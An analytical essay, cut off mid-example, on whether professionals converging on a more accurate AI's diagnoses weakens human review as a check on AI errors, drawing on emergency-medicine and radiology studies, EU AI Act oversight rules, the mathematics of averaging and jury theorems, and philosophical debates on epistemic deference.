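# Is it a safety problem if human judgement converges on a more accurate AI?

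## What convergence is and why it could matter for safety

On some tasks that call for trained judgement, artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give the right answer more often than the professionals who use them. People who learn this have a reason to move their own answers toward the AI's, a shift called convergence. Convergence can make each person more accurate, but it could matter for safety because it can also leave fewer people able to notice when the AI is wrong.

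*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) gives a current example. It compared o1, a model that OpenAI released in December 2024, with two experienced physicians. Each listed likely diagnoses from the written records of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from the model, and when they had to guess, they mostly said they could not tell. At triage, the first quick assessment on arrival, o1 named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of 79 cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the two physicians. *Science* published the study on 30 April 2026 with slightly different figures. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study* reported 76 patients, and Semafor's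 *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported 67% for the model and 55% for physicians.

The sample is small, and the whole gap between o1 and the better physician at triage comes down to nine patients. By admission, when everyone had more information, o1's lead had narrowed to 79.7% against 75.9%. The model also worked from text alone, while a doctor at the bedside can look and listen, and none of the researchers sees the result as a case for replacing doctors (KIOS, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, 2026). On the other hand, o1 is now an old model, and Microsoft claims that a newer diagnostic tool is more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026).

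If a physician knows the Boston figures and the model's diagnosis differs from hers, she should side with the model if the track record is all she has to go on. If she is the better of the two physicians and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model alone is right in about 30% of cases (0.658 × 0.456) and she alone is right in about 19% (0.342 × 0.544). The model is therefore right in about 62% of the disagreements where one of them is right. If the two tend to make mistakes on the same cases, both percentages fall by the same amount and the model's share rises. Measured disagreements show a similar pattern. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, from skin cancer to fake videos, and found that people and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. They disagreed and the AI was right in 21% of all cases, and they disagreed and the AI was wrong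 in 13%, so the AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements.

So siding with the AI is the better bet, and it loses nearly two times in five. What would justify an exception? Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes a rule: follow the AI by default, but hold back if

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
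- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees; or
- one has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The emergency physician can often cite the last of these, because she has seen the patient and o1 has not. Evidence of recurring errors is harder to find, because someone must first have compared the AI's answers with something else.

### The terms

Convergence refers to a change in people's answers, whatever the cause. One cause is deference, which means adopting a source's answer because the source is more reliable, rather than because one has checked the answer. A person can also converge without deferring, for instance by reading the AI's reasons and finding them good. Philosophers disagree about how far deference should go. Some hold that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons (preemption). Others, including Lange, hold that one should weigh the verdict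 together with those reasons (the total evidence view). An override is a person's decision to reject the AI's or algorithm's answer. Unaided judgement is what a person concludes without seeing the AI's answer to that case.

Suppose three nurses estimate that a patient will stay in hospital for 7, 10 and 16 days, and the patient stays 10. The collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth. The average here is 11, so the collective error is 1. The average individual error is the mean of the nurses' own squared distances from the truth, which are 9, 0 and 36, so it is 15. Diversity is the variance of the estimates around the group's average, not a measure of differences in the nurses' backgrounds. Here it is the mean of 16, 1 and 25, which is 14. The diversity prediction theorem states that the collective error always equals the average individual error minus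 diversity, in this case 15 minus 14.

Error correlation is how far two judges err on the same cases and in the same direction, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A systematic error is a mistake that the AI makes every time a certain kind of case appears, such as reading one rare tumour as healthy tissue in every patient who has it. If the AI only misreads an occasional blurred scan, its mistakes are scattered rather than systematic.

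### Two routes to convergence

Human judgement can converge on an AI's quickly when people see the AI's answer before judging. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 breast X-ray exams, half of them from women with cancer. They flagged 59% of the exams as suspicious without AI support and 46% with it. The AI by itself flagged 36%, so the radiologists moved more than half of the way toward its rate.

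An institution can block this route by controlling who sees what, and when. In the screening programme in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each exam independently and without the AI's results, while the software scored it separately. Exams went to a consensus meeting if a radiologist found them suspicious or the software gave them its top risk score, and the doctors could see the AI's findings only at that meeting. A milder version lets people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and Chen tested both orders with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave the first opinion, 82% when it gave the second and 75% with conventional resources only. In a trial of that size, the three-point difference between the two orders may be due to chance.

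Convergence can also happen slowly, through a lasting change in unaided judgement. Someone who has worked beside an AI for years, or trained on its answers, may come to weigh the evidence as it does, and will then give its answer even without seeing it. Hiding the AI's output no longer helps, because the opinion the institution treats as independent already reflects the AI's habits, including any systematic error. Loss of skill is a related but different worry. A doctor who stops practising unaided judgement gets worse at it, and so has more reason to rely on the AI next time, but she does not come to judge as the AI does. Berger and colleagues raise that possibility, citing earlier work on deskilling, and Lange calls it expertise atrophy. Neither measured it, and the evidence for convergence from seeing the AI's answer first is much more direct than the evidence for lasting change.

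### Deciding and checking

A person who works with an AI can have two jobs, and many people have both without being told. One is to decide the case, which she does well if the final answer is right, wherever it came from. The other is to check the AI, which she does well if she objects to its wrong answers and accepts its right ones. Someone who always copies an AI that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but will catch none of its mistakes.

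The breast X-rays show a less extreme version. With the AI's output in view, the radiologists correctly cleared 322 of the 379 healthy exams, up from 253. Their overall accuracy rose from 75% to 81%, almost level with the AI's 82%. But they flagged only 295 of the 379 cancers, down from 318 without help. The AI alone flagged 261, so the radiologists had moved toward its misses as well as its correct answers, though we can't tell from the counts which cancers they gave up. These results need some caution because half of the exams showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. The radiologists who originally screened these women flagged only 34% of the exams, so part of the shift may have corrected an excess of suspicion.

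Berger and colleagues found a similar tension. They compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision, with a tie-break procedure, in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. Using decisions that people had already made, they estimated that the tie-break procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall. On the cases that the AI got wrong, however, it was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. Overall accuracy was still higher because the AI was right 77% of the time.

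Nobody in the tie-break procedure saw the AI's answer, so convergence did not cause this problem. In more than half of the disputed cases where the AI was wrong, the second person gave the same wrong answer. People and AI evidently find some of the same cases misleading, and a reviewer whose errors correlate with the AI's is a poor check on it even if she has never seen its output. A reviewer can therefore be independent of the AI's answer without being independent of its errors, and convergence by either route threatens both kinds of independence.

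### Human review as a safeguard

Every hospital misses some diagnoses, and it can treat most of them as quality problems rather than safety problems. Scattered mistakes by many doctors harm different patients in different ways, and a colleague who judges the case differently may catch some of them. A systematic error in a widely used AI repeats wherever the same kind of case comes up. If the people working with the AI have converged on its answers, the error can persist because their agreement looks like confirmation. Institutions that rely on those people to stop the AI's errors then have less protection than they think.

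The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the stated aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to do both of the jobs above. They check by detecting anomalies and unexpected performance, and they decide by disregarding, overriding or reversing the output in a particular case. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This rule assumes that two people catch more errors than one person. How many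 more depends on their error correlation, and both people start from the same machine's match.

The duty does not apply yet. High-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The official text on EUR-Lex sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law covers. Systems on the market before those dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until then, the closest duty is a general one to support the AI literacy of staff, which already applies, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

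Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. Moreover, the physician who sides with the more accurate model is not obviously biased. Given the track record, she is making the better bet each time, and a warning about over-reliance does not tell her which of the model's answers to doubt. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, infers from older research on automation that a more capable AI is harder to supervise, because people trust accurate systems more and detect fewer failures when they trust them. The post offers no new measurements, and whether the effect is large enough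 to matter is an empirical question.

Whether convergence makes people safer also depends on whether the mistakes they avoid by moving toward a better source would have done more harm than the AI mistakes they no longer catch. In the breast X-ray study, the AI's support led to 69 fewer false alarms and 23 more missed cancers. On that set of exams, it was a net gain only for someone who thinks a missed cancer is less than three times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio would be different in ordinary screening, which has far fewer cancers. The benefit is easier to measure than the harm, because any decent trial will show a gain in average accuracy but may not show a rare error that nobody catches.

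The evidence therefore has to show when the accuracy gained from convergence outweighs the loss of error detection. That depends partly on how much more accurate the AI is than people, and partly on how strongly their errors were correlated before convergence, because reviewers who already share the AI's blind spots would miss many of its errors anyway.

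## What the mathematics of averaging says about a group that follows an AI

An AI can be more accurate than every member of a group but less accurate than the average of their judgements. If they all copy it, each member becomes more accurate but the average becomes less accurate. In other groups, copying the same AI improves both. Fairly simple algebra distinguishes these cases and shows how much a less accurate person can still contribute.

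### The diversity prediction theorem

The diversity prediction theorem, which the three nurses' estimates illustrated, holds for any group and any numerical estimate:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

To prove it, call the truth t, the group's average c and one member's estimate x. The member's miss has two parts, her distance from the group's average and the average's distance from the truth:

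x − t = (x − c) + (c − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − t)² = (x − c)² + 2(x − c)(c − t) + (c − t)²

Averaging each term over all the members turns the left side into the average individual error. On the right, the first term becomes diversity, and the last, which is the same for everyone, is the collective error. The middle term disappears because the differences between numbers and their average add up to zero. So average individual error equals diversity plus collective error, which is the theorem rearranged. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, proves the same result geometrically, as a case of Pythagoras's theorem.

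The social scientist Scott Page, who made the theorem well known, illustrates it in *Leveraging Diversity* with guesses that the statistician Francis Galton collected about the weight of an ox. The average squared error of the individual guesses was 2,956, so a typical guess missed by about 54 pounds. Subtracting the diversity of the guesses, 2,955.4, leaves a collective squared error of 0.6, a miss of less than one pound. An AI that missed by five pounds would have been far more accurate than the typical guesser, but if everyone had copied it, the collective squared error would have risen from 0.6 to 25.

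A smaller example, with invented numbers, makes it easier to see what is going on. Suppose the truth is 100 and five people estimate 80, 90, 105, 110 and 120. An AI estimates 104. It beats all five, since even the best of them misses by 5. Now suppose that a second group of five shares a bias, so that each of its estimates is 10 higher: 90, 100, 115, 120 and 130. (One member of this group is exactly right, so the AI no longer beats everyone, but it is still much better than most.)

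| | Average individual error | Diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, unaided | 205 | 204 | 1 |
| Second group, unaided | 325 | 204 | 121 |
| Either group, if everyone copies the AI | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Copying the AI makes the members of both groups much more accurate on average. In the first group, it also raises the collective error from 1 to 16, because diversity falls by 204 while the average individual error falls by only 189. In the second group, it cuts the collective error from 121 to 16.

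The two groups are equally diverse, so diversity can't determine whether copying does harm. The first group's mistakes fall on both sides of the truth and nearly cancel, while most of the second group's fall on the same side. Full convergence replaces the group's average with the AI's answer, so it raises the collective error whenever the average was closer to the truth. To know which group it has, a hospital would need a track record for the average of its doctors' unaided judgements, not just the AI's record against each doctor separately.

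### Why more diversity is not always better

The theorem is an identity that holds for any list of numbers, so it does not prove that diverse groups are more accurate. People sometimes read it that way, perhaps because the equation subtracts diversity from the average individual error. But changing a group's diversity means changing its estimates, which usually changes the average individual error too. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* correctly concludes that, of two groups with the same average individual error, the more diverse one has the more accurate average. It adds that increasing diversity can often increase the average individual error.

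Adding random noise to people's estimates makes the group more diverse but its collective estimate slightly worse. Suppose each of n people adds an independent random number with mean zero and variance v to her estimate. On average, this raises the average individual error by v but diversity by only v(1 − 1/n), so the collective error rises by v/n. Romaniega gives a two-person example in which diversity more than triples and the collective error becomes more than forty times larger.

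Page himself made this mistake in a lecture that Romaniega quotes, where he reasoned that a crowd can only be badly wrong if its diversity is small. The second group above is a counterexample, with a collective error of 121 and a diversity of 204. A large collective error only requires the average individual error to be much larger than diversity. As Romaniega acknowledges, Page gets this right in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he warns that choosing the three most diverse people makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate.

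Romaniega overreaches in the other direction, though, by claiming that more diversity always raises the maximum possible collective error, which he equates with the average individual error. Suppose two people both say 110 when the truth is 100, then change their answers to 95 and 105. Their diversity rises from 0 to 25, but their average individual error falls from 100 to 25. Diversity only sets a lower limit on the average individual error, because the collective error can't be negative.

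The theorem holds for squared distance and for every other measure of error in the family called Bregman divergences. Each is defined by a smooth curve that bends upward everywhere. The divergence from x to y is the gap at x between the curve and its tangent at y. The curve x² gives squared distance. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* credits David Pfau with showing that every Bregman divergence satisfies the theorem, and proves that no other measures do.

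Actual harm may not follow any of these measures. Suppose a drug dose is safe within 10 milligrams of the right amount and equally dangerous anywhere beyond that. If the right dose is 100 milligrams and three doctors suggest 100, 100 and 160, their average is 120, which is dangerous even though two of them were exactly right. Picking one doctor's suggestion at random would be safer. So the case for protecting a group's average from an AI is only as good as the case for averaging, which depends on how much harm a large error does compared with several small ones.

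### Moving part of the way

People rarely copy an AI completely. Suppose each member moves a fraction w of the way from her own estimate toward the AI's answer, a:

new estimate = (1 − w)x + wa

The group's average moves by the same fraction, to (1 − w)c + wa. Each person's distance from the average is multiplied by (1 − w). Diversity is the mean of the squared distances, so it is multiplied by (1 − w)². If everyone moves halfway to the AI's answer, the group loses three quarters of its diversity.

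In the first group, moving halfway cuts diversity from 204 to 51 and the average individual error from 205 to about 57, but raises the collective error from 1 to 6.25. In the second group, the same move cuts the collective error from 121 to about 56. The first group's average individual error is lowest when its members move about 94% of the way, while its collective error is lowest when they don't move at all.

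This is partly bad luck, because the group's average and the AI both overestimate. If the AI had said 96 instead of 104, it would have been just as accurate, but its error would have been in the opposite direction from the group's. Moving 20% of the way would then have put the average exactly on 100, though moving all the way would still have produced a collective error of 16. A small amount of convergence can therefore reduce a group's collective error even when a large amount would increase it.

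It is possible to reverse partial convergence if w is known, because the original estimate is

x = (new estimate − wa) / (1 − w)

Someone who started at 80 and moved halfway toward 104 now says 92, and (92 − 52) / 0.5 recovers the 80. An analyst who has the converged answers, the AI's answer and the right w can therefore reconstruct all the original opinions.

In practice the conditions are hard to meet. People will differ in how far they move, and the same person will move further on some cases than on others. Dividing by (1 − w) also magnifies small inaccuracies. If people have moved 94% of the way to the AI's answer, rounding an answer by half a unit puts the reconstructed opinion off by about eight units. At w = 1 the original opinion can't be reconstructed at all. Recording people's estimates before they see the AI's is much easier, although it doesn't undo a lasting change in their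 unaided judgement.

### When a less accurate person still adds something

Nobody knows the truth in advance, so a practical rule for combining forecasts has to rely on track records. Bates and Granger (1969) developed one for two forecasts, setting each method's weight from its past errors. They tried it on forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either forecast alone. Most forecasters consider this one of the founding works on the subject, according to Clemen's *Combining forecasts* (1989).

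Applied to a person and an AI, the rule needs three numbers. Call the AI's typical error A and the person's typical error H (strictly, these are standard deviations), and their error correlation r. Assume that neither is biased, so that each is right on average over many cases. If the person's answer gets a weight of k and the AI's gets 1 − k, the expected squared error of the combination is

(1 − k)²A² + k²H² + 2k(1 − k)rAH

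When k is zero, this is A², the AI's own expected squared error. Raising k slightly above zero changes it at a rate of 2A(rH − A), which is negative only if r is smaller than A/H. So giving weight to a less accurate person reduces the expected squared error only if the correlation between her errors and the AI's is below the ratio of the AI's typical error to hers.

Suppose the AI's typical error is 4 and a person's is 8, so the ratio of the AI's error to hers is 0.5. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for her answer in the average is 20%, which reduces the expected squared error from 16 for the AI alone to 12.8. At a correlation of 0.3, her best weight is about 11%, and the error falls only to 15.3. At 0.5, her best weight is zero. If the AI improves until its typical error is a tenth of hers, her best weight reaches zero at a correlation of just 0.1. If the person's accuracy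 stays the same, then as the AI becomes more accurate, her errors must be less correlated with the AI's for averaging to improve on the AI's answer.

Above the threshold, the best weight on the person's answer is negative. The person's answer then indicates which way the AI has probably missed, and the best combined answer moves from the AI's answer in the direction away from the person's. This works in theory, but it requires a very good estimate of the correlation, and a poor estimate could easily do more damage than ignoring the person.

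Even ordinary weights are hard to estimate. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, notes that practitioners have often preferred a simple average to the optimal combination, and that this is usually explained by error in estimating the weights. As Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out, a simple average requires no information about accuracy or dependence. But it treats all the forecasts as interchangeable, which may be reasonable for a panel of economists. For the AI and the person above, with unrelated errors, a simple average has an expected squared error of 20, which is worse than the AI alone.

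The assumption that neither side is biased also matters. An AI can be right on average over all cases and still make a systematic error on one kind of case. A person whose answers deserve no weight overall may be the only one who gets those cases right, but a group that gives her answers the same weight in every case will ignore them.

### How many judges a group really has

The same reasoning extends to larger groups. If n people are equally accurate, have no bias and share an error correlation of r between every pair, the expected squared error of their average is one person's expected squared error multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For independent people it would be multiplied by 1/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges would do as well as the group:

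effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this kind of equivalence between dependent sources and a smaller number of independent ones. At a correlation (r) of 0.3, five people are equivalent to 2.3 independent judges, and a hundred people to 3.3. Adding more people can never raise this number above 1/r, which is 3.33.

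When people follow the same AI, their errors become correlated even if they were independent before. Suppose people's typical error is 8, and their errors are unrelated to one another's and to the AI's. The AI's typical error is again 4. Each person minimises her own expected squared error by putting 80% weight on the AI and 20% on her own judgement, which reduces it from 64 to 12.8. But everybody's answer then contains the same 80% of the AI's error, so the correlation between any two people's errors rises from 0 to 0.8. Averaging twenty such answers reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent answers would.

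The table below gives the expected collective error for three invented groups. The last column gives the error if someone collects and averages the unaided judgements before combining that average with the AI's answer, using the best weights.

| Group | No AI | Each person puts 80% weight on the AI | Everyone copies the AI | Unaided average combined once with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, unrelated errors | 12.8 | 10.8 | 16 | 7.1 |
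| 20 people, unrelated errors | 3.2 | 10.4 | 16 | 2.7 |
| 20 people, error correlation 0.5 | 33.6 | 11.6 | 16 | 10.8 |

For twenty people with unrelated errors, sensible individual use of the AI more than triples the collective error. For twenty people who already tended to make the same mistakes, it cuts the error by about two thirds. A small group of independent people gains a little. The last column is the best in every row, so a group can use the AI and avoid the harm in the second row. That harm comes from counting the AI's answer twenty times, once inside each person's judgement, instead of once for the whole group.

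The gap between the last column and the column for individual use is large only in the first two rows. If people's errors were already strongly correlated, collecting their unaided judgements takes a lot of effort for a small improvement.

### Questions with a yes or no answer

Many judgements, such as whether an X-ray shows a cancer, have no numerical answer to average. When a question has two possible answers, a group can take a majority vote instead. The main result about such votes is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are, then the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

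Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, considers three voters who are each right two times out of three. The majority is right if exactly two of them are, which has a probability of 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 12/27, or if all three are, which has a probability of (2/3)³ = 8/27. The total is 20/27, or 74%. For larger groups, one adds up the probabilities of every possible correct majority. A large enough group can reach a reliable majority verdict even if its members are only slightly better than chance. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority is right 62% of the time with 250 voters and 98% of the time with 10,000.

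Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the voters are independent, and they may not be if they all consult the same AI. If eleven people are each right 70% of the time and vote independently, their majority is right about 92% of the time. The majority is right only 85% of the time if they all copy an AI with 85% accuracy. As few as seven independent people at 70% would do better.

Yet copying is the right choice for each of them, as it was for the emergency physician, because the AI is right in 71% of their disagreements with it. Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, show that this holds in general. In their model, everyone hears the view of an opinion leader, and each voter also has some private evidence. If the voters know the leader is more reliable than they are, rational ones follow the leader every time, so the majority is exactly as reliable as the leader,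 no matter how many people vote. If they know the leader is less reliable, they ignore the leader and the jury theorem applies as usual. Cato and Inoue conclude that good leaders may be bad for a democracy.

As with averages, the remedy is to include the AI's answer only once. If the eleven people vote without seeing that answer, and it is then added with the weight of two votes, the combined majority is right 95% of the time, assuming the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs. This is more accurate than either the people or the AI alone.

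Copying the AI occasionally barely changes the group's overall accuracy, but it removes much of the group's ability to outvote the AI's mistakes. If each of the eleven people copies the AI on a random fifth of the questions, the majority is right 92.5% of the time, slightly more often than with no AI. If they copy on half of the questions, it is right 87% of the time. On the questions that the AI gets wrong, the majority is right 92% of the time without copying, 66% when people copy on a fifth of the questions and 15% when they copy on half.

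When the AI is wrong, a person votes correctly only if she relies on her own judgement and that judgement is right. If she copies the AI a share s of the time and her own judgement is right with probability p, the chance of this is (1 − s)p. Once it falls below one half, the majority vote of a large group will almost certainly be wrong whenever the AI is. People who are right 70% of the time reach that point when they copy about 29% of the time, and people who are right 55% of the time reach it at about 9%.

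Cato and Inoue also test a less extreme version of their model, with voters who are each right 55% of the time on their own and who copy better leaders more often, but not always. The jury theorem fails when the leader is right 80% of the time and people copy him 20% of the time, but it holds when the leader is right 60% of the time and people copy him 5% of the time. A large enough electorate therefore does better with the worse leader. But with the same figures and only eleven voters, which is much closer to the size of a hospital committee, the majority is right about 74% of the time with the better leader and 64% with the worse one.

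### Deference that keeps independence

Estlund argues that a shared influence doesn't automatically destroy independence. The jury theorem requires that one voter's being right not change the probability that another is right, and voters can meet that condition while following the same leader. In his example, the leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time and are right 60% of the time. He assigns probabilities to the eight possible combinations of right and wrong so that the voters remain independent of each other. Compared with a case in which they ignore the leader and are right 55% of the time, they have become more accurate without losing independence.

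But they can't defer at random. If a leader is right 70% of the time, someone who agrees with him on a random 70% of questions is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Estlund calculates that she would have to be right at least 70% of the time for that much deference to leave independence intact, so she must choose with some skill when to disagree. He compares a reader who rejects a newspaper's advice arbitrarily with one who can detect the paper's blind spots. If an AI is right 85% of the time and she agrees with it on a random 85% of questions, she is right about 75% of the time, and she would need 85%. An emergency physician who has examined the patient may sometimes have the extra knowledge to tell when the AI is wrong, but someone who reads the same file as the AI probably doesn't.

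Estlund's example is less reassuring for safety because, whenever the leader is wrong, his two voters are either both right or both wrong, so asking the second voter adds no information in those cases. The voters are independent over all cases only because they disagree unusually often when the leader is right. A group could therefore pass a test of independence on its overall record and still fail as a check on the AI's errors.

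Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) drop full independence, a premise they call notoriously violated, and prove a jury theorem on weaker assumptions. In their theorem, large crowds remain fallible but still do better than small groups.

In 2026, Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, in *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, applied the idea of an opinion leader directly to AI. In their model each person first picks the most plausible of several options. The AI then reveals its own choice, each person switches to it with a fixed probability, and the option with the most votes wins. They assume that the people's first choices are independent of one another and of the AI's, and derive a minimum probability that the correct option wins. The guarantee requires the people's own advantage to survive the worst case, in which the AI backs a particular wrong option. If g is the gap between the average person's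 chance of picking the right option and her chance of picking that wrong one, and s is the probability of copying, the condition is

(1 − s)g > s

With two options, this gives the same limits as before, 29% for people who are right 70% of the time and 9% for people who are right 55% of the time.

Karge and colleagues illustrate the result with fifty people, three options, a gap of 0.3 and an AI that is right 80% of the time. Without the AI, the group's guaranteed probability of success is 78.9%. If each person has a 5% chance of copying the AI, the guarantee rises to 82.7%. They conclude that moderate AI influence is provably beneficial in this setting.

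That conclusion doesn't follow, because both figures are lower bounds, and a higher lower bound doesn't imply a higher probability of success. If the fifty people are equally good judges, a standard approximation puts the actual probability at about 99% in both cases, so the AI makes almost no difference. The condition for the guarantee is more useful than the bounds. With a gap of 0.3, the guarantee no longer holds once people copy the AI more than about 23% of the time. A more accurate AI doesn't raise that limit, because the condition doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy.

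## The philosophical case for deferring, and its limits

Voters who copy a more reliable opinion leader are acting rationally, even if the group does worse as a result. Philosophers discuss the general case as epistemic authority, meaning authority over what to believe rather than what to do. They largely agree that someone who recognises a better judge should take its verdict very seriously, but disagree about whether she should still give any weight to her own reasons. The answer affects how much independent judgement would remain in a group of perfectly rational people.

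### The track-record argument

The best-known argument for setting one's own reasons aside comes from Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who wrote about political authority, and Linda Zagzebski, who carried his ideas over to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Applied to an AI, it goes like this:

1. On questions of a certain kind, the AI is right more often than you are.
2. If you adopt its answer every time, you will be right as often as it is.
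3. If you let your own reasons count, they will sometimes lead you to a different answer. (If they never do, they make no difference.)
4. When your answer differs from the AI's, yours is more likely to be wrong.
5. So letting your own reasons count makes you less accurate.

For example, if a doctor is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 85% of the time, a doctor who copies the AI on a random 90% of questions and answers the rest herself will be right 83.5% of the time.

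Zagzebski concludes that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them, which is known as preemption. The content of the belief makes no difference, because if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. Something counts as an authority for a person if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to form a belief that survives their own reflection by adopting its belief than by working the matter out themselves. Even thermometers and GPS systems can meet this test. Arnon Keren agrees with her about preemption, but argues in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) that her explanation of why it is rational fails, because she overlooks important differences between political authority and authority over belief.

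The fourth step is the weak one. It is true of disagreements on average, but the doctor can choose when to override the AI. If her errors are unrelated to the AI's, the AI is right in 71% of their disagreements, as it was for the eleven voters, or odds of about 2.4 to 1. Suppose she notices a clue, such as a blurred patch on the scan. Overriding the AI is then more likely to be right than deferring if such clues are more than 2.4 times as common in disagreements where the AI is wrong as in those where it is right. A track record can't rule out the existence of a clue that reliable.

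The argument also fails for many numerical estimates, as the rule for combining two forecasts showed. In the earlier example with unrelated errors, where the AI's typical error was half the person's, giving her estimate any weight below 40% does better than using the AI's alone. But if she gives it more than 40%, she would have done better to copy the AI, and she may have no good way of knowing what the limit is. In *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz also claim to prove formally that preemption is false, given reasonable assumptions about reliability.

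### Why an expert's verdict might cancel one's own reasons

In their talk *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited form of preemption on other grounds. They argue that an authority's belief gives a layperson an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop treating something as evidence.

Grundmann illustrates the idea with a man who sees some red-looking widgets and then hears from a trustworthy colleague that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance no longer supports that conclusion. Similarly, a layperson who learns what an expert thinks has reason to believe that the expert has already considered her evidence and evaluated it better than she can. If she adds her own evidence to the expert's verdict, she will probably count it twice or give it the wrong weight.

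As Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, presents the argument, it has two premises. If a layperson adds evidence that the expert has already considered, her confidence will end up at least slightly different from the expert's. And if it does, it is most likely irrational. This holds only if she has no reason to believe that

- she has relevant evidence that the expert lacks;
- the expert is relying on reasons from outside the expert's own field; or
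- different conclusions from the same evidence could be equally rational.

The second premise is doubtful for an AI, which can be much more accurate than a person and still make poor use of some of the evidence they share. Adjusting the AI's answer slightly toward the person's opinion may then improve it, even though she has seen nothing new. Grundmann is right that she could easily adjust too much, so she should be cautious, but she can still give her own reasons some weight.

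Jennifer Lackey, a critic of preemption, suggests following an authority unless one is sure it is wrong. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that people can be sure and still be wrong, and that laypeople are often sure because they know so little about the subject. The Monty Hall puzzle, one of Grundmann's examples, supports Hexsel's reply. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that doesn't hide the prize, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but about 85% of people stay with their first choice.

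Hexsel, though, defends preemption only for people who are far less competent than the authority, and physicians are not laypeople. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, also requires a substantial gap, and gives 80% against 78% as an example that is normally too small. In the Boston emergency study, o1 led the better physician by about 11 percentage points at triage and by less than 4 at admission. The same AI might therefore be an authority for a physician at triage but hardly one at admission a few hours later.

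### Weighing the verdict together with one's own reasons

Defenders of the total evidence view treat an authority's verdict as one weighty reason among others. Lange counts Jäger, Lackey and Katherine Dormandy among these defenders. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger objects to preemption in cases where the person and the authority already agree. Suppose a doctor has a good reason for a diagnosis and an AI then makes the same diagnosis. Under preemption, she should now believe it only because of the AI's diagnosis. If the hospital later finds a fault in the AI, a colleague who also relied on her own reason will still have some support for the diagnosis.

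Grundmann answers that relying on the expert is safer even when the layperson and the expert agree, since the layperson may have been right by luck. He also points out that preempted reasons don't disappear from a person's mind. A doctor who stops trusting the AI can presumably go back to her own reasons, if she formed any before reading its answer.

Neither view gives much protection against an AI's mistakes about evidence that everybody has. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and a doctor 70%, and their errors are unrelated. Taken separately, the AI's answer has odds of 19 to 1 of being right, and hers about 2.3 to 1. If she weighs both correctly, she sides with the AI every time, just as she would under preemption. She should override it only when her own judgement on the particular case is more than 95% reliable. The total evidence view permits this, but she would have to recognise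 such cases.

### A doctor who notices something new

The two views differ less when the person knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose a patient has chest pain. From the written record alone, an AI estimates a 1% probability of a blood clot in the lungs, and the doctor would have estimated 5%. She then sees that one of the patient's calves is swollen, which nobody has written down. Suppose this swelling is six times as likely in a patient with a clot as in one without, whatever is in the record.

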